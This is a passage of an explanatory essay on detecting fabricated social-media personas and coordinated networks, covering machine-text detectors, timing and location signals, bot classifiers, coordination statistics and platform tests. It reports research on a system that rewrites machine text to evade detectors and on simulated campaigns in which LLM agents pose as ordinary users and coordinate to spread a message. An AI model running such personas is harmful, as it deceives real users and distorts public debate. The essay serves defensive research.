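However, the researchers later built a system that rewrites machine text in the style of specific people and aims to avoid detection. On single Reddit comments, it evaded all nine detectors they tried. Averaging scores over many comments made its output detectable again, but only beyond about 50 comments. At 40 messages a week, Carol would pass that number in her second week. Five texts were enough to detect it on blogs, whose more formal writing was unlike the system's training data.

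That test is more relevant to real platforms than a plain AUROC because the researchers counted only performance at false positive rates of 1% or less. They also suggest that the system's computing time, about 5.6 seconds per text, could limit its large-scale use. This would hardly matter for one persona, since six months of Carol's messages would take less than two hours to process. For 100 personas, it would take about a week on one processor.

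Most of the models in these tests were small, and all were well behind the best systems of late 2026. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that their main conclusions also held for the somewhat newer Qwen3 models. Other evidence suggests that newer models are harder to detect. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) cites a study of Japanese text in which OpenAI's o1 wrote more like people than the older GPT-4o did.

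Detection is also less certain in other languages. Mikros describes research on attributing machine-written text in 18 languages, in which methods lost accuracy when applied to a different language family or script. A detector that works on Carol's English posts therefore needs separate testing before anyone relies on it for a persona who writes in Greek.

### Machine-written posts by real people

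Axios reports that Claude's watermark can appear in text that a person wrote and then asked Claude to proofread, format or translate. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the presence or absence of a watermark doesn't prove whether AI generated the text or a person wrote it.

Detecting machine-written text is weaker evidence that an account is fake when more genuine users post such text. If a share h of genuine accounts post text that a detector would correctly flag, a flag can multiply the odds that an account is fake by at most 1/h. That limit is 100 if one genuine account in 100 posts machine-written text, but only four if one in four does, even with a better detector.

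Looking at more posts doesn't solve this problem either. Consider a real nurse in Ohio who thinks in Tagalog and has Claude translate everything she posts. After 100 posts, an investigator could correctly be almost certain that a model had written her English, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she doesn't exist. Detectors have a record of flagging the unaided prose of people writing in a second language, and these people also have good reason to use a model, so they are doubly at risk of being mistaken for fabricated personas.

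When a detector flags a post as machine-written, the type of post may be more informative than the flag itself. Plenty of people would ask a model to tidy up a long complaint to the council, but fewer would use one to write "lol same" under a neighbour's photo. An account that uses a model for all its most casual replies is probably more suspicious than one with polished essays. However, every detector does worst on very short text, such as a three-word reply.

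## What one account's timing, device and location give away

Even when a reply is too short for a machine-text detector to assess, the platform records when the account sent it and from which device and connection. Over months, those records can show a good deal about how somebody runs the account, even if the posts are well written.

### What a platform records

Suppose Carol answers a neighbour's question about the library. The neighbour sees the answer and when it was posted. The platform can also see the type of device and its IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and gives its rough location.

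| | What the platform can see | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Active hours and gaps | Logins, likes, page views and posts | Times of public posts and replies |
| Reply speed | When the account opened a message and when it answered | Time between a public post and a public reply |
| Device and network | IP address, type of device, browser or app | Nothing |
| Registration | Date, contact details and IP address at sign-up | The date, on some platforms |
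| Growth of contacts | When the account gained or lost each one | Current totals, unless somebody saved earlier ones |

Researchers outside the platforms have had to use an account's profile, language, posting hours and contacts to guess where it operates, as Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) note in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*.

Websites can also track how an AI agent moves around a page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared agents by the timing of their requests, their network signals and their behaviour in the browser. Claude sent requests quickly and consistently over repeated trials, Gemini sent them slowly but evenly, and the gaps between ChatGPT's requests varied the most. Like a model fingerprint, this timing could suggest which software runs Carol's account, but not who operates it.

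### Measuring irregular timing

A common measure of irregularity is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

It is close to 0 for an account that posts on a timer and rises as the gaps become more uneven. Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare a busy account with a quiet one. Here are three invented accounts, with five gaps each:

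| Account | Gaps | Average | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a timer | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 hours | 4 hours | 0.14 hours | 0.04 |
| Ordinary person | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 8 and 10 hours | 4 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.03 |
| Program posting in bursts | four of 30 seconds, one of 238 minutes | 48 minutes | 95 minutes | 1.98 |

The program that posts in bursts has the highest score, so a high CoV doesn't mean that a person is posting. The measure also doesn't account for the time of day. Carol would look strange if she were active at four every morning, but Dev is a nurse and might work nights.

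*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time between posts to separate AI agents that posted on their own from agents that people were prompting. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents normally check the site at set intervals of four hours or more and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes its posting times less regular.

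Li collected 226,938 posts from 14 days and could score only the 9,838 authors who had posted at least five times. Li interpreted the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

Those percentages are uncertain because nobody knew which agents people had prompted. The scoring left out 82% of authors, and for an author with only five posts, one long pause can decide the result. When Li extended the observation period from ten days to fourteen, some authors who had looked regular no longer did, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points. Promotional wording and the owners' profiles were not significantly associated with the timing classes.

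Li therefore relies mainly on what happened after a security breach took Moltbook offline. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He attributes this to people having to log their agents in again. But elsewhere he writes that autonomous agents needed no such help and resumed posting before the human operators did. He also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although his start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

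*Form Without Function* (2026) took nearly the opposite view of irregular timing on the same site. Counting comments as well as posts, it found that 99 of the 100 most active agents it examined had a CoV well above 0.7 but median gaps under four minutes, in many cases under one. It concluded that the agents were automated, which is more convincing than Li's view because hardly anyone can keep up such a pace for long. One account in Li's own data, ClaudeOpenBot, published 8,337 comments in about ten hours, with a median gap of 2.2 seconds.

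Extreme speed is good evidence of automation, but moderately irregular timing is weak evidence either way. Moltbook's four-hour cycle also made regular timing unusually easy to look for, and Li acknowledges that platforms without such a cycle may need other methods.

### From Botometer to graphs

Bot classifiers combine many of these signals into one score. They are designed to detect automated accounts, so even a perfect one would miss a fabricated persona whose operator types every post.

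Botometer, for years the best-known bot classifier, used an account's profile data, text and network of contacts. Katyal (2026) describes the work that followed in *Account-history features for social bot detection*. In 2017, Cresci and co-authors showed that earlier classifiers did much worse on "social spambots", which their operators had designed to look human. Researchers then built larger datasets, including TwiBot-20, with 229,573 users, and TwiBot-22, with nearly a million labelled accounts.

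The newer datasets record which accounts are connected, which suits graph-based classifiers such as BotRGCN. These classify an account partly from its neighbours, so an account whose contacts are mostly known bots is more likely to be flagged, even if its own profile looks normal.

Some of these classifiers perform poorly on accounts that language models run. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared its detector with 11 others on two collections. Fox8-23 contains real Twitter bots that posted machine-written text, and BotSim-24 contains bots from a simulation. The table shows how often five of the detectors were right.

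| Detector | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN, best version on Fox8-23 | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| SEBot | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| LMBot | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| CACL | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| TRACE-Bot | 98.5% | 97.5% |

TRACE-Bot uses profile data, scores from machine-text detectors and the order of an account's actions. It writes those actions as a string of letters representing original posts, reposts and replies, then measures how much software can compress the string, because repetitive behaviour compresses well. Using this behavioural evidence alone, it was right 88% of the time on the Fox8-23 dataset but only 55% on BotSim-24.

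Profile data alone did as well as the full system on Fox8-23 and slightly better on BotSim-24, where it scored 99%. These results call for caution because the human accounts in Fox8-23 came from older collections, such as Gilani-17 and Midterm-2018. A classifier that sees when each account opened may partly be learning which collection the account came from. The researchers also split each collection at random, so the detector always trained on accounts much like those in the test.

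Katyal's results are open to a similar objection. He gave a classifier 24 features of an account's history and profile, such as age, follower counts and the digits in the username. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.977 on 2,432 Twitter accounts, compared with 0.830 for one that used text. Combining the two gave 0.981. Katyal argues that these features matter more now that language models can rewrite any text, because an operator can't change the platform's record of when an account opened.

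That argument is sensible, but the test was easy. Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts and only 1% of the bots. The typical human account had roughly 10,000 followers, and the typical bot had fewer than 200. A real retired teacher with 150 followers would have looked more like the bots. The data predate modern language models, and Katyal simulated their effect by tidying up links, hashtags and capital letters.

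His classifier's precision was 93% on a collection in which 43% of the accounts were bots. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 15% on a platform where 1% of accounts are fake.

### Unfamiliar accounts

It is fairer to test a classifier on accounts unlike the ones it was trained on. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, using data from a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. A program controlled when the bots posted, followed and liked. It was trained with rewards for spreading influence and penalties for getting caught.

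The researchers trained two feature-based detectors on three standard collections each, then ran them on accounts from the experiment. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 56% on a set in which about half the accounts were bots. The highest F1 score, 0.678, came from a detector that flagged every account as a bot. Retraining on data from the experiment helped a great deal, raising one detector's F1 score from 0.559 to 0.723, but a platform would need labelled examples from the new campaign to retrain this way.

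The participants' reports had a precision of 67%, higher than that of any detector without retraining. Accounts reported once were bots 47% of the time, and those reported four times were bots 86% of the time. However, nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Combining reports with detectors worked better than using either alone. The experiment was small, with only 86 of the recruits taking an active part.

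Classifiers fail on new accounts partly because each collection of accounts has its own topics, dates and types of bot. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to remove those differences. It summarises every profile and posting history in the same format, then penalises the model for using features that reveal which collection an account came from. The researchers trained it on 13 earlier collections and report that it beat existing methods on two later ones.

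Detection scores also depend on which human accounts the bots are compared with. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that choosing those accounts at random inflates scores, and recommends using genuine users who post as often as the bots. Carol is much harder to tell from a busy local campaigner than from someone who posts twice a year.

### Checking a claimed location

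The location in an account's profile can also conflict with where the account connects from. If Carol's profile says she lives in Leeds but the platform's records consistently show her posting from another continent, either she has moved or the profile is wrong. Until recently, people outside the platform could rarely make that comparison.

X announced its "About this account" feature in October 2025 and began rolling it out on 21 November, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) and Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). The feature shows the country or region where an account is based, the date it joined and how often its username has changed. It sometimes also shows the country of the app store the account connects through.

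People immediately started checking political accounts. Axios (2025) reported that several accounts supposedly run by Trump-supporting American women were based in Thailand, and that a fan page for Ivanka Trump appeared to connect through the Nigerian app store. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard had found popular accounts, supposedly run by Americans, in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. Displayed locations have also given away a group of Iranian journalist personas.

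Some of the locations X displayed were wrong. It listed the American author Hank Green's verified account as based in Japan, Fortune reported. Travel or a VPN, which routes a connection through another location, can change the displayed country. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an outdated method of estimating locations and said that some old accounts also showed the wrong country of creation, according to Social Media Today. Fortune also reported that nothing tied the newly revealed accounts to foreign governments. Human Rights Watch warned that the feature endangers users whose governments pursue critics abroad.

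Chuai and colleagues studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. They chose equal numbers that X placed inside and outside the country, so their study doesn't show how common mismatches are. Before X's location feature appeared, the mismatched accounts posted more misleading, scam-related and cryptocurrency content, but they didn't lean further left or right. They were also 15 percentage points more likely to have changed their usernames and 27 points more likely to carry X's warning about a possible VPN.

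Chuai and colleagues estimated the effect of disclosure by comparing changes in activity between the mismatched accounts and the matched group over the same weeks. The mismatched accounts became 13.1% less active relative to the matched group. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no significant change in Europe. The researchers take this regional pattern as a sign of deliberate misrepresentation, since an American is more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia. That inference is plausible but indirect, because they had no information about individual owners.

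The average post drew about as many replies and reposts after X began showing account locations as before, perhaps because the location is on the profile page, which most people never open.

When the researchers later checked, X had suspended 125 of the 4,100 mismatched accounts and 14 of the 4,100 matched ones. Mismatched accounts were about nine times as likely to be suspended, but 97% of them had not been. The researchers recommend treating a mismatch as a reason to look more closely, not as grounds for punishment. The check also can't catch a persona whose operator lives in the country the persona claims.

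### How fake accounts' habits changed from 2024 to 2026

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the technology company Two Six Technologies, describes how pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X behaved over three years. The company counted accounts that didn't openly belong to either government and that either were automated or misrepresented who ran them. Its models had an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%.

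These accounts halved their output, although one might expect language models to have greatly increased it. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. Operators reused old accounts for new campaigns, which makes account age less informative.

The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. Pro-Russia accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, and pro-China accounts used more English and less Chinese. Two Six Technologies thinks the operators are probably using AI to translate and improve content, but probably not to create new accounts.

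Accounts on both sides posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia ones fell silent for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. Two Six interprets this as imitation of human habits. Some of the silence could result from posting less. If an account posts at random moments around the clock, a given six-hour stretch will be empty about 5% of the time at 12 posts a day, and about 22% of the time at six posts a day.

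Most of the accounts reached almost nobody, typically getting one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russia accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post, though some of those responses came from other fake accounts.

The results cover only persistent accounts that at least sometimes took an openly pro-Russia, anti-Ukraine or pro-China line, so they would not include Carol, who talks about a library in Leeds. Two Six also left out accounts created to push a single story and "deep cover" accounts that discuss only another country's politics.

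## Detecting coordination between accounts

An account can look ordinary in its timing, device and location and still belong to a persona network. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. A single Twitter account changing its username is unremarkable, but when a group of accounts keep swapping usernames with one another, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

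Most bot classifiers miss coordination because they judge accounts one at a time. Sophisticated operations also mix automated accounts with accounts run by people. This mixture led researchers to examine the connections between accounts, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detectors. Pacheco and colleagues checked the bot scores of coordinated accounts in three case studies. In two of them, most of the accounts looked human.

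Research sped up after 2018, when Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) review 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*.

### From shared actions to clusters

Most of the methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Record what each account did, such as which links it posted, which posts it shared, whom it replied to, what text or images it published, and when.
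2. Give rare actions more weight than popular ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the pairs that are too similar for chance to be a likely explanation.
5. Look for clusters among the accounts that remain linked.

This can link Carol and Dev even if they have never followed or replied to each other. The weighting matters because plenty of strangers share the same popular story. A common formula is

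weight of an action = ln(all accounts ÷ accounts that did it)

If each account did each thing once, the similarity of two accounts is

similarity = sum of squared weights of the actions they share ÷ √(A × B)

where A and B are the sums of squared weights of everything each account did. In this invented example, 10,000 accounts share links:

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Carol | Dev | Moira |
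|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news story | 5,000 | 0.69 | yes | yes | yes |
| Council budget document | 10 | 6.91 | yes | yes | no |
| Gardening page | 100 | 4.61 | yes | no | no |
| Nursing page | 100 | 4.61 | no | yes | no |
| Knitting page | 100 | 4.61 | no | no | yes |
| Recipe | 100 | 4.61 | no | no | yes |

If every link counted equally, Carol's similarity would be 0.67 with Dev and 0.33 with Moira. With the weights, it is 0.69 with Dev and 0.01 with Moira, because a news story that half the accounts shared provides almost no evidence about who runs them.

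Many methods also require both accounts to act within a set time. The windows in the studies that Mannocci and colleagues review range from one second to 11 days. Short windows give stronger evidence. If two unconnected people each post a link at a random moment in the same day, the chance that they do so within a minute of each other is about 0.14%, compared with 8% for an hour. But short windows miss accounts that coordinate more slowly. Fixed windows can also separate actions close in time, since 10:59 and 11:01 fall in different hours. Overlapping windows fix that but require more computing.

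The fourth step is the weakest in practice. In three of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 0.5% or 1% of links. A rule like this keeps some links even on a platform with no coordination, so a human needs to check the results. Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers usually choose such thresholds without much theoretical reason.

### Five cases on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of shared action:

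| Shared action | Subject | What turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Accounts submitted to a bot-checking service | 7,879 accounts that had shared usernames |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| Sequences of hashtags | 2018 US midterm elections | 1,809 accounts, over 617 daily instances |
| Reposts | The White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation | Separate clusters for and against the organisation |
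| Posting times | Cryptocurrencies | Accounts talking up particular coins, along with ordinary spam |

The username search found six accounts that passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. They posed as political fundraisers and tried to take money from both sides. A classifier that examined one profile at a time would have been very unlikely to detect the connection between these accounts.

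The researchers also labelled accounts by hand in three of the cases. Precision was high for reposts, even with less active accounts included. Precision was low for posting times, mostly because many of the tweets were unrelated to cryptocurrencies, although the accounts posting them were also coordinated. Recall was unknown, as it generally is on live platforms.

### How many links arise by chance

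With about 5 × 10^11 pairs among a million accounts, even a tiny error rate produces the flood of false links described earlier. An investigator can reduce the number by requiring several coincidences at once. If the coincidences are independent and each has probability p for two unrelated accounts,

false links = number of pairs × p^(number of coincidences)

Suppose p is one in 10,000 and the platform contains a network of 100 personas, which form 4,950 pairs. Suppose also that each of those pairs has a 50% chance of showing each coincidence.

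| Coincidences required | Links between unrelated accounts | Links between personas | Share of links that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000,000 | 2,475 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,238 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 619 | 99.9% |

Requiring three coincidences loses three-quarters of the detectable links between personas but removes practically all the false ones. The remaining 619 links are still plenty to connect the network.

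Looking for clusters of linked accounts also helps distinguish coordination from chance. If 500,000 false links fall at random among a million accounts, each account has one on average, but the expected number of triangles, in which three accounts are all linked to one another, is only about 0.17. A network of 100 personas with half its pairs linked would contain about 20,000 triangles. An investigator loses this advantage by accepting looser clusters, in which each account needs a link to only one other member, because the same rate of false links can connect roughly 10,000 unrelated accounts into one group.

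A null model describes what the accounts would do if they acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues outlined one way to build it but left it for later work. Software would repeatedly shuffle the record of which account did what and count how often two accounts came out as similar as they are in the real data. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) tests every pair of accounts against a null model and converts the result to a score. Accounts that act together then appear as a block of high scores in a table comparing every account with every other.

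Timing evidence also needs a null model. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, Li looked at 877 posts where at least two of the four most prolific commenters had commented. He compared the gaps between their comments with those that random, independent arrivals would produce. If the accounts shared a script, the gaps should cluster around a fixed interval. I think random arrival is too easy to reject as a null model, though, because new posts attract most of the replies, so unconnected accounts will often comment close together.

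### When real people react to the same news

The table above assumes independence, but a campaign's genuine supporters are not independent. Suppose 2,000 real people want to save the Elm Road library, and the local paper reports the closure at 9 a.m. Many of them share the article, use the same hashtag and post within the hour. Each of these coincidences might be rare among pairs of accounts across the platform but occur in three in ten pairs of supporters.

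The supporters form about two million pairs. With a 0.3 chance of each coincidence, the three-coincidence rule links 2.7% of these pairs (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or about 54,000. It links only 619 pairs of personas, so the share of correct links falls from 99.9% to about 1%.

Even that may be too optimistic, because Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news sites produce identical messages. If one click supplies the article, the hashtag and the wording, the three matches aren't independent, and two accounts that share the article will also share the rest. If the timing matched too, the rule would link about 600,000 pairs of supporters. Looking for clusters wouldn't help, because these supporters would form a cluster too.

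People can post similar content without sharing a cause. Memes and viral trends also align what people post, through emotional contagion or a sense of shared identity, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026).

As with shared slogans, the remedy is to compare suspected personas with genuine supporters of the same cause. In the earlier example, Carol and Dev looked similar because only 10 of 10,000 accounts had shared the council's budget document. If only 20 of those accounts were campaigning for the library, including all 10 sharers, the document's weight among campaigners would be 0.69 instead of 6.91. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* describes a case in which such a comparison changed the conclusion. Earlier studies had suggested that different states coordinated their influence operations on social media, but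 the statistical evidence disappeared when 2025 research included ordinary accounts for comparison.

The comparison also discounts overlap that came from a common operator, so the investigator needs more data to reach the same confidence. Mannocci and colleagues say the field still lacks well-defined null models, which makes results from different platforms and campaigns hard to compare.

### Campaigns run by language-model agents

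Two groups have simulated campaigns in which language models control the accounts. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put 50 agents on an imitation of X. Ten of them had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom already leaned towards the campaign's message. All ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried three versions, with three runs of each:

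- the campaign agents knew only their goal;
- they also knew which other agents were on their side;
- they also met every five rounds to propose tactics, which another agent ranked and sent back to them.

| | Goal only | Known teammates | Group decisions | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of posts in meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
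| Share of reposts that went to fellow campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | not reported |

In the first column, agents that had no list of their teammates still directed 82% of their reposts to them, presumably because the teammates were the accounts promoting the candidate. Telling agents who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as having them hold meetings, so an operator could save some work by skipping the meetings.

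The researchers present this as coordination that emerged without explicit guidance. According to their appendix, however, the prompt for known teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination", so that version is weaker evidence of emergence than the first. The posts were also similar partly because ten copies of one model were promoting the same candidate. The ordinary agents included opponents of the campaign, and a comparison with only the candidate's supporters would have been fairer. With ten campaign agents, the network also had little room to become denser.

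In the other, much larger simulation, *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran two campaign scenarios on a simulated platform. Each scenario had 13 matched pairs of runs with 10,000 simulated civilians. One run in each pair added 1,000 campaign accounts and a manager that sent them private guidance. A further run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts, mainly to show that the software could handle that scale. The agents ran on Gemma 4 31B.

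In the matched runs, about half of the civilians had an interaction involving a campaign account. The campaigns moved civilians' simulated opinions by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, compared with the runs without a campaign. Olejnik and colleagues say this is not an estimate of real persuasion.

The paper's measure of coordinated posting was 1.000 in every run of both scenarios. A score that never varies is hard to learn much from, and the paper reports it only for runs that included a campaign, so there is no baseline for how coordinated the civilians looked on their own.

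Neither group tested whether a detector could pick out the campaign accounts. Orlando and colleagues measured the kinds of similarity that detectors use, and the differences in the averages are encouraging for defenders. But an investigator can't tell from averages how many ordinary agents they would wrongly flag while catching all ten campaign accounts.

### Varied posts with a common purpose

*TeleTwin* points out that most coordination methods rely on surface overlap, such as identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing. A language model can word every post differently, and software can spread the posts over a day. Olejnik and colleagues therefore expect some campaigns to show "semantic coordination without text reuse", which a detector that looks only for copied sentences posted minutes apart would miss.

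Pacheco and colleagues considered this in 2020, with GPT-2 in mind. They argued that even paraphrased posts would probably carry the same hashtags, because the campaign would still be trying to reach the same people. More generally, personas with a common goal have to praise, attack or amplify the same things, however they phrase it. The simulation by Orlando and colleagues supports this. In the version with group meetings, one agent suggested that each member stress a different part of the message to reduce repetition, yet that version produced the most similar posts.

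Rewording probably defeats the simplest detectors, but accounts with a shared goal probably still have targets in common. Neither simulation shows how visible those targets would be in a campaign that was trying to hide. An agent told to spread one hashtag as widely as possible is among the easiest kinds to detect.

The bigger difficulty is that a cause's real supporters have the same targets as the fabricated accounts, so shared targets only link an account to the cause. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, more than 80% of the ordinary agents who already leaned towards the campaign had adopted its hashtag by the time they had seen ten campaign posts. In the simulated *IO Factory* scenario about trust in public institutions, 43% of the civilian posts that the researchers measured were about that subject by the end. An investigator who searched for the campaign's hashtag or subject would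 have found many accounts that weren't part of the campaign.

Two accounts sharing a target is stronger evidence of coordination when few other accounts share it. If Carol and Dev both keep reposting an obscure account that no other library campaigner has heard of, that suggests coordination much more strongly than the fact that they both praise the library, which means little.

### What researchers have tested on real platforms

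Crude coordination is still common on real platforms. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that repeatedly posted identical or nearly identical text. These accounts produced 495 million coordinated posts between May 2024 and March 2026, roughly one per account per day. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists copied text templates and concentrated reposting among the simplest and most persistent tactics.

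These findings show that many operators don't vary their text, but they can't show how many do, because a search for near-identical posts misses any network that rewords its posts.

Tests on known influence campaigns are similarly biased towards networks that platforms have already caught. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares its method with three established coordination detectors on accounts from real campaigns, and separately uses Fox8-23, the collection of Twitter bots that posted machine-written text. For the real campaigns, the researchers chose as many control accounts as campaign accounts. This makes the comparison between detectors fair but inflates their precision.

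Most of the studies that Mannocci and colleagues review used Twitter, and few followed a campaign across several platforms. Comparing every pair of accounts takes so much computing that some researchers analysed as little as 1% of their data. Outside researchers are also losing access to platform data. Mannocci and colleagues think generative AI could make coordination harder to detect, but they say its effect is still unknown.

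### Genuine movements that look coordinated

The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found contained 404 accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags on a single day before the 2018 midterms, and 1,175 accounts over a longer period. The accounts were using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president for its users whenever gun violence killed someone. The method correctly identified the accounts as coordinated, but most of them presumably belonged to people who wanted stricter gun laws and had agreed to let the app post for them.

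The Hong Kong result is just as hard to interpret. One cluster supported the protests and posted in English, and the other two opposed them and posted in Chinese. The researchers say their method doesn't show whether coordination is malicious or benign, or whether the accounts are automated.

Platforms disagree about what counts as inauthentic coordination. When a propaganda campaign known as Spamouflage targeted the Hong Kong democracy movement, Google and Twitter classed it as an influence operation, while Reddit found the posts poor and one-sided but not against its rules. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then not turn up. Facebook's head of security said the company wouldn't have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers neither used fake accounts nor tried to mislead Facebook users. False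 identities aren't conclusive evidence of manipulation, since some participants in the Arab Spring hid their names to avoid government reprisals.

After investigators find a cluster of accounts, they usually try to determine whether the group is real or fake. They check bot scores, whether the accounts were created around the same time, and whether the platform later suspended them. Mannocci and colleagues observe that nearly all the research on authenticity measures automation, which also casts suspicion on bots that are openly labeled as bots. A suspension shows only that the platform also suspected the accounts, perhaps for the same reason.

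*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* concludes that the structure of a network isn't enough by itself to detect coordination. A tightly connected cluster can suggest central organisation, and Orlando and colleagues' campaign agents did form one, but so would twenty friends who run a library campaign and share everything the others post. Mannocci and colleagues also warn that someone could use detection tools to silence particular groups or minorities.

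A cluster can contain both real and fabricated accounts. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that sincere activists can become "unwitting agents" of a state's operation by passing on its stories. Olejnik and colleagues describe a newer version, cyborg propaganda, in which real people post material that a central organiser has shaped with AI. If 100 personas join 2,000 real library campaigners and a detector puts them all in one cluster, fewer than 5% of its accounts are fake.

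## How well platforms find fake accounts in practice

A platform that finds a cluster of library campaigners can also check the phone numbers and devices behind the accounts, which should help it tell 100 personas from 2,000 real supporters. But platforms rarely publish their error rates, so some researchers have tested the platforms by buying fake activity and seeing how much of it disappears.

### Buying fake accounts

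The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run this kind of test since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round. The researchers set up 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. Between September and November 2025, they paid ten commercial providers for followers, likes, comments, shares and views. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 100,000 of these.

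The report puts the cost at €252, but it gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements. Even if the real figure was twice that, each fake like or comment would have cost about half a cent.

The researchers measured the remaining engagement after four weeks and checked the accounts after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement left | Engagement left in the 2024 round |
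|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| X | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 93% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | almost 100% |

TikTok has two figures because the report's table and text disagree.

Platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, a real improvement on 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. The average gives all seven platforms equal weight, so the share of the 30,000 accounts removed may differ. Without VKontakte, a Russian network, the average would be 43%.

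Removing a fake account doesn't always remove its engagement. Bluesky deleted more than half of the fake accounts, but all the engagement the researchers had bought there remained. A post can therefore still look popular after many of the fake accounts that engaged with it are gone.

User reports helped little. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. X removed only 2.5%, although it had caught most of the fake accounts on its own. Its software had presumably already missed or cleared the remaining ones. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts the researchers showed it, but not from the others.

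These results only roughly indicate whether platforms would detect a persona like Carol. The accounts were cheap and liked whatever customers paid to promote, which was mostly commercial content such as cryptocurrency scams. A platform that leaves 96% of them in place probably wouldn't detect a retired teacher with months of ordinary conversation behind her, and X's much better result doesn't show that X would. Cyabra, a company that analysed newer fake accounts for the report, found that they increasingly comment under posts by journalists and influencers instead of boosting one another, which makes them harder to distinguish from real users.

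The researchers also had GPT-4o write posts for a persona, and software published them on all the platforms without further human help. Machine-written posts received fake engagement faster than human-written ones on X and Instagram, and more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers found no consistent sign that platforms guard machine-written posts more closely.

### What a persona needs besides text

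Carol needs an account to post, and most platforms check new accounts by texting a code to a phone number. Her operator therefore needs a number, a device, an internet connection and a way to pay for them. If Dev's account shares any of these, the platform may be able to link the two accounts.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge for text-message verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The prices below are averages for the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

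| Country of the phone number | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

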